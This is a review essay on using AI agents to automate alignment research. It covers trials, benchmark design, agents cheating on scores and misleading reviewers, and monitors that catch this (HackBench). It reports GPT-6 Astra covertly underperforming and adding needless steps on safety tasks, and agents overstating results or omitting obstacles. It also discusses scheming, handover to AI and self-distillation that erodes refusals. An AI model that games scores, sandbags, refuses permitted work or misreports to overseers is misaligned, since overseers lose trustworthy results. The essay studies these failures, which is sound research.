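In most of this research, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. A company that uses AI to align its next system needs a weaker model to work on a stronger one. The trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was a first test of this. The early Opus was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 on one index of general capability compared with Sonnet 5's 156. It had already had some training relevant to alignment, but not most of the training Anthropic gives its production models.

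Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets, and raised the model's alignment score on the Petri audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

That is an impressive result for so little data, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. It was searching for solutions that did well on this audit of ten failures, while Anthropic had to train a product for everything its users might do with it. The trial also doesn't show that a model could align a much more capable successor, or one that was trying to hide its misbehaviour.

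### Questions that need an expert's judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that no program can score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as if they were submissions to a leading AI conference. They call this a "shadow evaluation". The answers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look them up, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

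One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, studied the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is recognisably alignment research. The other studied how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data that differ from its usual data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and credits for running experiments.

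Both authors rejected the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both authors still found a few minor results interesting. In one, a model trained only on the style of misaligned answers did not become misaligned more broadly.

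The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, so engineering was not what held them back. Before the trial, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own.

The agents failed mostly in deciding what to do with the results. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods. It tried the first, saw some encouraging results and dropped the other two, ending the exploration after five hours. The other agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It then concluded that no such signal could work, which its grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

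Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed a different approach. This suggests that AI systems may be better at criticising research than at doing it. Kirgis and colleagues can't confirm this, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as perceptive.

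Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Six days is also much less than the months people spent, though more time might not have helped, since both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

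The second agent's false conclusion matters most for delegation, because an AI system that reports "this approach doesn't work" after a weak test could lead people to abandon a good line of safety research. Nguyen recognised the mistake after working on the same question for a long time, and most reviewers of AI research may not have done that.

### Inventing a method as good as a human one

AI agents can fail at research even when their ideas can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost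 thousands of dollars. Two newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

This is capabilities research, but inventing alignment methods requires similar skills. The result looks very different from Anthropic's 0.97 against 0.23, perhaps partly because the human baselines differed. Anthropic's agents competed with one week of work by two people in April, and with ideas that nobody had been able to test in August. Epoch AI used a successful published technique, which is closer to what a company would lose if it left the work to AI.

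### Deciding what to measure

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta studied something closer to conceptual research. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model designed benchmarks for AI research agents and had ten rounds to improve each one. After every round, other models attempted the tasks, and AI judges checked whether the benchmark was valid, correct, feasible and useful. A low score for the models attempting the tasks means that the benchmark is hard, and so leaves room to measure progress.

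Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which makes it almost useless for telling strong models apart. Li and colleagues also had the agent build a test of whether authors' replies to reviewers really answer the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence human instruction, and 65.9 on the version built from a detailed specification and source material chosen by a person.

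Human advice during the work also helped. An agent building a benchmark about hidden bugs in training code had stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues continued the run in two versions, one with advice from a person and one without. The advice was to set tasks lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaved. The benchmark built with this advice was harder for Muse Spark, which scored 64.2 on it and 88.1 on the one built without advice.

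The AI judges found two problems that could not be detected from the scores alone. One benchmark had leaked its answers to the models taking it, which produces the same high scores as easy questions. The agent had also cited a book chapter but saved only the university's homepage.

Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and Li and colleagues ran each condition about once. The detailed instructions also came with better source material, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from human judgement rather than the documents. A harder benchmark does not necessarily measure the right thing, and none of these benchmarks was about alignment. Li and colleagues expect the need for human help to change as models improve, but they think people do not yet know how to delegate the choice of which problems are worth measuring.

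### Cheating and catching it

Agents that work towards a score sometimes find ways to raise it without doing the research. In Anthropic's April trial, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another agent, which was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were right, ran them against tests and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified both entries.

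Chen and colleagues looked for cheating more systematically, using a monitor that read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, in 10 it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

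Resubmitting a method is a fairly mild offence, and a company can prevent it by averaging several scores. Disguising a forbidden plan is closer to what would make delegation dangerous. The monitor detected this in about 0.5% of attempts, though Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Li and colleagues also introduce HackBench, a benchmark that tests how well monitors find this sort of cheating. It consists of 169 transcripts of AI agents doing research, each with at least one cheating command. In 41 transcripts the agent cheated of its own accord, and in the other 128 a model inserted the cheating afterwards. A typical transcript is more than a million characters long and contains 264 commands, and the monitor has to identify the one that is cheating.

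The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands in an average transcript, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheating. Its average score, which combines these two measures for each transcript, was 65 out of 100. Six of the eight monitors scored below 53. If Chen and colleagues' monitor had missed cheating at the same rate as Claude Opus 5, the true number of cases would have been about 54 instead of 39. This is only a rough illustration, because their monitor had to find dishonest attempts, not individual commands. HackBench contains no honest transcripts, so it can't measure how often a monitor would accuse an agent that hadn't cheated.

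An agent can also do honest research and then describe it misleadingly. Owen and Bye found that the agents' reports overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating in their two projects, where the agents gave up attractive claims in favour of less interesting negative ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that these two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

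### A model that did less when the research was about safety

In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra kept adding unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model. In September, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told people he was "very worried" about this, Transformer reported. OpenAI published its investigation in November, and Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

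*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article from IT之家, reports that OpenAI used pairs of coding tasks to test whether GPT-6 Astra performs differently on safety research than on capabilities research. The code in each pair was technically identical, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, to make one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

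Most of the gap came from cases in which Astra did not openly refuse. When OpenAI excluded the open refusals, the gap was still 5 percentage points. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded cases in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

The simplest explanation is excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look harmful, such as writing an attack or training another model to evade a monitor. Astra may have learned to avoid such work without learning to say that it was doing so. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and telling Astra to be careful increased it by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out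 motives that never appeared in its reasoning.

Even if the motive was harmless, the effect on research could be serious. In one case, Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of a data export and decided not to mention the omission, so a researcher who trusted the export would be working with incomplete data. In OpenAI's everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, because most of the shortfall in the coding tests left no such trace in Astra's reasoning.

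The result also complicates the expectation that, because empirical safety research and capabilities research need the same skills, AI will automate both at about the same time. Astra had the skills but used them less when the work appeared to be about safety. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misbehaviour. People noticed because the work went badly and they had another model to compare Astra with. The comparison would have been much less useful if the other model had learned the same reluctance.

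### Research that no experiment has tested

Companies could detect a problem like Astra's sooner if they routinely measured how well each model does safety research. Several benchmarks exist for AI research in general. RE-Bench, for example, compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning engineering problems. The blog post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) names two benchmarks for particular parts of safety research, AuditBench (for techniques that check a model's alignment) and SAEScientist-Bench. No large benchmark covers the whole field, although AI companies build or buy some safety research tasks for internal use.

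The post argues that a broad benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models, and would give companies a reason to compete on safety research as they do on capabilities. It could also reveal that a new model was deliberately underperforming. A low score alone would not show whether a model was unwilling or unable to do the work, so the benchmark would need matched pairs like OpenAI's.

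Such a benchmark would mostly contain tasks with a clear numerical result, and agents already do best on those. Chen and colleagues' agents, for instance, needed an existing measure of each failure, so they had no target for failures that nobody has discovered yet or that are too rare in today's models for anyone to have written a test.

The speed of each trial also matters. Each method in that study took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. If one trial took two days, a single processor could run only 1/96 as many in the same time, and testing 150 methods would take 300 days of processor time. Agents could run trials in parallel, but trying many mediocre ideas would still be expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

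The experiments so far cover empirical research on known, measurable failures quite well, at least in small models. They include one early test of direct alignment work, on a model only slightly stronger than the one doing the work. The evidence on conceptual research consists of little more than the two rejected papers and a few benchmarks on other subjects. None of these studies required an agent to decide which dangers a company should prepare for, or to combine conflicting evidence into an estimate of whether the next model is safe. None followed a research programme through several generations of models, each helping to align the next.

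Some of the negative results may already be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the abilities needed for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. But each paper needs an expert who has worked on the same unpublished question and can spend days judging the answer, so evidence about open-ended research is likely to accumulate more slowly than the models change.

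## When AI systems could be trusted with research nobody can check

In each of the 2026 trials, a scoring program or a human expert could still assess the quality of the research. AI systems may eventually produce far more research than people can check. That research would be only as reliable as the systems themselves, and people would have to decide whether to trust the systems before seeing most of what they will do.

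### Replacing the people who check

Clymer, who proposed training AI researchers by rewarding good methods of inquiry, thinks human safety researchers should aim to make themselves obsolete by building AI systems that can safely replace them. Those systems, rather than humans, would then work out how to align a superintelligence.

Clymer defines handover as the point when AI agents do most of a company's software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. Suppose agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, equal to 5,000 eight-hour workdays, while a person still approves every deployment. That person couldn't check so much work, and wouldn't know if the agents made up some of the safety results.

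AI systems might take on the whole job of making superintelligence safe, or only the job of building a more capable successor that continues the work. A company could also ask a system to advise on whether people should trust that system with either job.

Under Clymer's standard, a company should hand over to AI systems if that is safer than keeping people in charge of the checking. People also make mistakes, leak secrets and learn to ignore alarms, so a handover could meet the standard and still end in disaster if people would have done no better.

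To be trusted with research nobody can check, AI systems must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires, including anticipating dangers and noticing where they might be wrong. They must also be more trustworthy, by which Clymer means that they are about as safe as they appear in tests.

Capability is easier to verify than trustworthiness. A company would work with the systems for several months, question them, and set them long projects, such as reproducing safety research from 2024 and 2025 that had been left out of their training data. If the systems are repeatedly right where the staff were wrong, the staff have good reason to think the systems are more competent than they are. But a system that was only pretending to be safe could produce the same record, so the record doesn't establish that the systems can be trusted later, on a job much longer than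 any test.

Clymer's main argument for trust is that behaviour rarely changes sharply without a cause. If AI systems behaved well in tests that resemble the job, are not faking good behaviour, and nobody has tampered with their training or will manipulate them later, they will probably behave well on the job too. Other arguments rely on control measures. Even if the systems are misaligned, these measures limit the harm the systems could do or let people verify the research behind the decision to hand over. Clymer also suggests giving AI systems a financial stake in people remaining in control, but expects this to provide less assurance.

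A commenter replied with the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of an economy and ruins it. The musician was sincerely kind and hasn't changed, but the new job needs a skill that the old one never tested. An AI system could fail in the same way after passing every test honestly.

The tests also can't closely resemble a job that would take people many years. Clymer argues that the systems would extend the tests as they work. Systems that start out as safe as human researchers would try to stay that way, for instance by questioning each other for signs of drift. If, at every step, they do this at least as well as people would, handing over the research never makes matters worse.

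Clymer illustrates the process with an AI system that imitates a particular researcher working for three months. Copies of it build a system that imitates six months of the researcher's work, which helps build one that imitates a year, and so on, reaching 16 years after six doublings. If each doubling had an independent 95% chance of preserving what made the first system trustworthy, the chance that all six did would be about 74%. Clymer thinks errors need not accumulate this way, because each system would look for faults and repair them. Another commenter doubted that a group of three-month researchers could do the work of one six-month researcher, since some thinking has to happen in sequence, and added that safe parts don't necessarily make a safe whole. Clymer conceded that the chain was a poor way to do it in practice and meant only as an illustration.

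The process also depends on the systems failing in different ways. A persuasive but mistaken idea could spread through a thousand copies of one model, and nobody would catch the mistake if people had stopped reading the work.

### What the systems would have to be good at

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research published a much longer essay on what deference requires, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Greenblatt considers deferring to AI systems that do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with dangers from other AI projects, and make strategic decisions. Doing this in a hurry would be extremely risky, and Greenblatt would much rather have more time, but it may be the best option left for a company that can't get more.

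The essay mostly assumes that scheming has been dealt with separately, because a schemer could pass the tests it proposes. Greenblatt thinks scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk at a careful company with months to spare. On the path companies are now on, however, he thinks slightly more of the risk comes from systems that aren't scheming but lack the alignment, judgement or ability that the work requires.

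AI systems are most likely to lack the abilities that people find hard to measure. They would need good judgement where feedback is poor or absent, as in conceptual research, foreseeing new dangers and deciding when to make AI more capable. They would also need to make an honest effort on work that nobody can check, instead of producing something that only looks finished.

Greenblatt suggests aiming for AI systems that have the judgement of top human experts and together behave about as well as a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers would. They would accept correction and shutdown, and leave decisions about humanity's long-term future to people. They would have to keep behaving this way while running as thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies, at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do about 21 years of work in five months.

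Greenblatt mostly rejects the objection that human experts disagree so much about alignment that matching their judgement may be too low a target for AI systems. Poor choices that some thoughtful experts would also make might slow the work fivefold, but would probably not ruin it, because AI systems could pursue many approaches at once and settle some of the disputes by experiment. Human researchers would bring the same disagreements to the work, so the objection is not a reason to prefer them.

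AI systems are getting better at this sort of judgement. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks on questions that experiments can't settle. Most of the score depends on how closely a model's ratings of arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI risk match those of human experts. The rest depends on whether its stated beliefs are consistent and how well it reasons about decisions involving copies of itself. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024. However, the same researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and a model that agrees with experts on arguments they can judge may still misjudge arguments that experts can't assess.

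In spring 2026, AI systems seemed far from reliably making an honest effort. Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research that April, describes systems that oversold their work, left out problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. They did this mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program can't easily check, which are the tasks where people would need to defer to AI systems. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model covertly held back, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

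### Systems that improve their successors

The first systems would not have to be perfect if they improved the ones that came after them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the original argument for expecting such improvement, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of what people want, its successors will probably inherit the distortion or make it worse. A corrigible agent, meaning one that helps people to correct it, instead prefers successors that share people's preferences. It will therefore try to reduce the distortion, even though it has those preferences slightly wrong.

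Christiano compared corrigibility to a basin, in which systems that start close enough to the middle end up there. Greenblatt extends the idea to a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. A corrigible system could still fall outside this basin, because it could try sincerely to improve its successor but lack the skill, or build one so capable that nobody knows how to align it.

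Staying in the basin takes extra work, which Greenblatt calls a tax and measures as a percentage of the work needed to make the systems more capable. Suppose a company needs six months of research to reach some level of capability. With a 50% tax, it needs three more months to keep its systems trustworthy at that level, and so a lead of about three months over a rival that skips this work. The tax might be negligible, or it might be 1,000%, in which case the extra work would take five years. Greenblatt expects it to become small eventually, and adds that AI systems could gain time by persuading governments to slow down or by giving rivals better alignment methods.

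Greenblatt guesses that systems given a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, though the essay has a question mark after that figure. The overall chance of success also depends on how likely a good start is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its systems are not schemers and, if they aren't, a 70% chance that they begin inside the basin. If every other case ends in failure, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%.

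### Handing over early, and in parts

Greenblatt recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum that can do the job, even though more capable systems would seem better able to manage all this. Weaker systems are less likely to be schemers, and people can oversee them more easily during training. They would also be fast enough. If their first task would take people a year, systems working 20 times as fast would finish it in 18 days, and systems working 500 times as fast would finish it in less than one day. That difference matters little if people have just spent several months preparing the handover. The first systems could then decide whether to hand over to something more capable, with far more working time than people have to make that decision.

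Companies might be tempted to train a stronger model rather than hand control to today's, because handing over control sounds more frightening. A company could keep postponing the handover while its models became more dangerous.

The minimum capability an AI system needs to take over the research may be dangerously high. Research in fields with little data might require a system to learn as much from a few examples as the best human experts do. A system that could do this, and could also train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. In that case, there may be no system that can take over the research but is still near human level. Greenblatt guesses that such efficient learning isn't necessary, but isn't confident. To keep the minimum low, companies could strengthen the abilities that safety research needs most, such as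 conceptual reasoning, without making their models more capable in general.

A company could hand over only part of the work at first. It could rely on AI systems for alignment research while people still made the strategic decisions, or accept a system's conclusions without checking them but restrict what the system could do while reaching them. Greenblatt expects such arrangements to matter well before full deference. They would also keep some human skills valuable for longer, since a company that trusts AI with its experiments but not its strategy still needs people with good strategic judgement. Eventually those people would slow the work down, and the company would have to either trust the systems with strategy too or accept the delay.

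### Testing for work that nobody can check

A company can start by testing its systems on pieces of the real research, but it can judge only the pieces that people can check. Greenblatt therefore also suggests tests on past research in fields that people understand better, like the string theory test that Carlsmith proposed. A company could also see whether its systems reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual work, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have. Giving a system an easy chance to cheat and seeing whether it does would take less effort.

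All these tests involve work that somebody can grade. To learn about work that nobody can grade, a company could measure how a system's behaviour changes as supervision gets weaker. It would train some versions with worse supervision than it could provide, then grade every version using the best supervision it has.

Suppose a company trains three versions of an AI system with reviewers who spend one hour, ten hours and 100 hours on each task, and finds that they do honest, careful work 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. Good behaviour then depends heavily on supervision, and the company has little reason to expect it on tasks that no reviewer could assess in 1,000 hours. If the figures were 89%, 90% and 90%, the company would have some reason to hope for good behaviour on those tasks. Greenblatt doubts that real results would be this tidy.

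The length of the work is less of an obstacle than grading it. If the systems will work alone for five months, a one-month test at 50 times human speed covers about four years of human work, and the company has to extrapolate only by a factor of five. But if checking conceptual research takes almost as long as doing it, experts might need years to assess the results of that test. Other parts of the job, such as building a more powerful successor, are too dangerous to include in a test.

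Developers may also adjust a system until it passes, and end up with one that does well only on those tests. They can check for this by holding back some types of test until the end. Greenblatt still doesn't expect such testing to give high assurance, and predicts a "huge mess" if a company has only a few months for it. Much of the work depends on human taste and labour, which AI can't replace before people are ready to defer to it.

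After the handover, the systems themselves would keep assessing how it was going and bring people back if that seemed better. This could catch many problems, but a system with poor judgement might not realise it.

### Whether the basin exists

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin is real, and worries more that it may be hard to reach. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) that the idea hides the most important failures.

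Gillen imagines a builder who can test a new type of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder soon fixes every leak that shows up on the lake. After that, the builder learns nothing from more lake tests, and success depends on knowing how storms and salt water differ from the lake. The lake stands for the laboratory, where an AI system has had little time to learn or reflect. The storm stands for the conditions the system faces after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

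Some flaws would appear only once an AI system was doing research that nobody could check. For example, a system might behave well out of habits it has never examined, then drop some of them when it examines them. Shipbuilders can calculate the force of a wave, but nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes an AI system's behaviour in situations far from those it was trained on. Training a system not to show a fault may remove the fault or merely hide it. According to Gillen, a helpful AI system would not solve this, because it would be guessing about its own future behaviour just as its developers are.

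Gillen accepts that better testing improves the odds a little, but concludes that building AI this way is almost certain to fail. Gillen made this estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every test and judging how many are plausible, and admits that this method could exaggerate the danger.

Clymer's proposal to move in small steps is a partial answer, since each generation would face conditions only slightly different from the last one's. Gillen replies that a system more capable than a human researcher might discover during the process that it no longer wants people to correct it, and would know how to hide this. That would be scheming, which Greenblatt's essay sets aside. But people would have to rule out scheming again in each generation, since a system could be sincere at the handover and change its mind after years' worth of reflection.

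### Small flaws over many generations

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on whether each generation shrinks or magnifies the flaws it inherits. Let F be the amount of flaw in one generation, r the fraction that it passes on, and e the amount of new flaw that appears each time:

next F = r × F + e

If r is below 1, the flaw settles at e / (1 − r). If r is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The table starts with one unit of flaw and adds one new unit each generation.

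| Generations later | Each passes on 95% | Each passes on 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 35.7 |
| In the long run | 20 | No limit |

Only the systems in the middle column correct the flaws they inherit, yet the two columns look similar after three generations. Even with correction, the flaw grows to 20 times its original size because new flaws keep appearing. Whether people could tolerate that depends on the effect of one unit of flaw.

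Real AI systems can get worse over repeated rounds of training even when nobody shows them bad examples. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a method in which a model learns from itself. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a request with an extra remark. Another copy, the student, sees only the request and learns to match the teacher's predictions. The trained student then becomes the next teacher. The technique that Epoch AI's agents failed to match belongs to the same family of methods.

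Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. The extra remark was harmless, such as "Excellent". After repeated rounds, one small open model's compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark rose from 26% to 94%, and another's rose from 31% to 97%. Their performance in mathematics and following instructions held up, so a company that tested only ability would have missed the problem. Compliance did not rise in this way when the remark told the model not to help.

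The second model also got worse when a simulated user praised its refusals, reaching 64%. Random harmless requests did not have this effect, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found specific ones that did. Larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, deteriorated more.

This result counts against assuming that a safe system learning from its own safe answers will stay safe without correction. It didn't test deference, though, because the models weren't trying to improve their successors, and nobody inspected them between rounds and repaired what had gone wrong, which the basin requires.

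It would also be hard to tell whether the correcting was working. Greenblatt is very uncertain how a company would estimate its chance of success, and notes that even the AI systems might not know how much effort to spend on staying trustworthy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that a favorable assessment could mislead people even if every result in it were accurate. People would have to decide when to hand over to the AI systems by comparing the risk of trusting them now with the risk of waiting while less careful companies catch up, though both risks are poorly known.

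### Conditions for a reliable handover

Clymer and Greenblatt broadly agree on what AI systems would need before people stopped checking their research:

- They are not faking good behaviour, and the company has grounds for believing this besides good test results.
- They are at least as good as human experts at every part of the work that people give up, including conceptual research.
- They work as honestly when nobody can check the result as when somebody can.
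- They keep these qualities through the equivalent of many years' work, and build successors that have them too.
- They don't all fail in the same way, so that some can catch the mistakes of others.

The disputes are mostly about whether anyone can meet these conditions and know it:

- Clymer and Greenblatt think that testing and repair could produce such systems. Gillen thinks this will miss the most important flaws unless people first develop a much better theory of how AI systems generalise.
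- Clymer expects tests of honest effort to be expensive but not hard to design. Greenblatt expects designing them to be a large part of the problem.
- Greenblatt thinks that the judgement of today's best experts would probably be enough. Others doubt it, because those experts disagree so much.
- Clymer expects a series of small steps to keep errors from building up, provided the systems look for them. Some of Clymer's critics expect trust to break down along the way.

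## Whether AI systems will be put to safety research in time

AI systems may become safe and competent enough to do safety research, yet companies may use them almost entirely to make AI more capable. Even if companies assign them to safety, the results may come too late, since a method for aligning a dangerous model is of little use once the model has escaped people's control.

### Two feedback loops

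Carlsmith describes the problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help people build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In the safety loop, people do safety research with AI systems they can trust, and the results let them safely use more capable systems for the next round. The safety loop has to either outpace the capability loop or hold it back.

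AI systems could help hold back AI development, because they can do safety work other than alignment research. For example, they could forecast how dangerous the next model will be, or help rival companies negotiate and verify an agreement to slow down. But if companies stop improving their models, the AI systems that do safety research stop improving too.

It matters whether AI speeds up capabilities research or alignment research first. Jan Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, imagines a future in which AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make as much progress as it would in 20 years at today's pace. Alignment research would make two years' worth if it went no faster than it does now. The 18-year gap would remain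 even if both fields then moved equally fast. Wehner also imagines the reverse, in which AI helps solve the main safety problems by 2032 while a shortage of computing power holds capabilities back.

### Which research AI speeds up first

Wehner forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The five safety areas in the forecast are interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. The five capabilities areas include better training methods, training data, and the software that lets a model work as an agent.

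Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, after skimming a sample of papers and reading AI-written reports on what researchers in the area do each day. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also scored the areas, and Wehner combined the two sets, giving more weight to the human scores. A higher score means AI is expected to speed up the area sooner. The table gives the average for each group of five areas.

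| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Work is routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| AI has plenty of past work to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Results are easy to check | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress is short of labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| A scheming AI would have little reason to sabotage it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
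| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is the search for better pre-training algorithms, which needs so much computing power that extra labour helps less. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and its results are very hard to check.

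Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and calls it highly uncertain. The result depends on the weights, and an advance in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time. The scores also leave out how far the work can be split among many agents and how often a person would have to step in.

The table shows that the forecast depends more on how easily safety results can be checked than on the weight given to labour. That weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the safety and capabilities averages equal, so a moderate change would not reverse the forecast. If safety results were as easy to check as capabilities results, the safety average would rise to 6.39, almost level with capabilities. The 2026 trials support the emphasis on ease of checking, since agents did their best work when a program could score it.

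One reader objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than safety research. That assumption may hold for improvements to current language models, but inventing the transformer, the design those models are built on, was not routine engineering. Wehner agreed that the forecast becomes much less relevant if advanced AI requires another such invention.

Another reader objected to averaging over the risk of scheming. Alignment research might keep up with capabilities if the AI systems aren't schemers and would fall far behind if they are, so an average describes neither case. Wehner agreed that treating the cases separately would be better, though leaving the factor out doesn't change the order.

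The same reader expected progress in capabilities research to get harder to measure. Once a model does well on most week-long tasks, developers need even longer tasks to tell whether the next model is better, and waiting for those results might slow capabilities research. Many safety experiments could still use tasks that last minutes, although some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

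### How the cost of safety changes as AI improves

Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for the investment in safety that a technology needs at each level of power. Greenblatt's tax on keeping AI systems trustworthy is a version of this. Most technologies do little to change their own safety tax. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or sign treaties, but AI could help with both. The tax therefore rises if AI gets good at capabilities research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed.

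A company that gives 5% of its research effort to safety has one unit of safety work for every 19 units of capabilities work. If AI makes each unit of capabilities work ten times as productive but each unit of safety work only three times, the company has to raise the safety share to about 15% to keep the same balance. If the two figures are the other way round, 1.6% is enough. (This takes the present balance as adequate, which it may not be.)

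Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people would find it hard to build up enough independent power to threaten humanity, especially if companies were watching for it. By the time AI is vastly smarter than people, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of how to align it. In between, AI would be dangerous and the theory of how to align it would still be incomplete.

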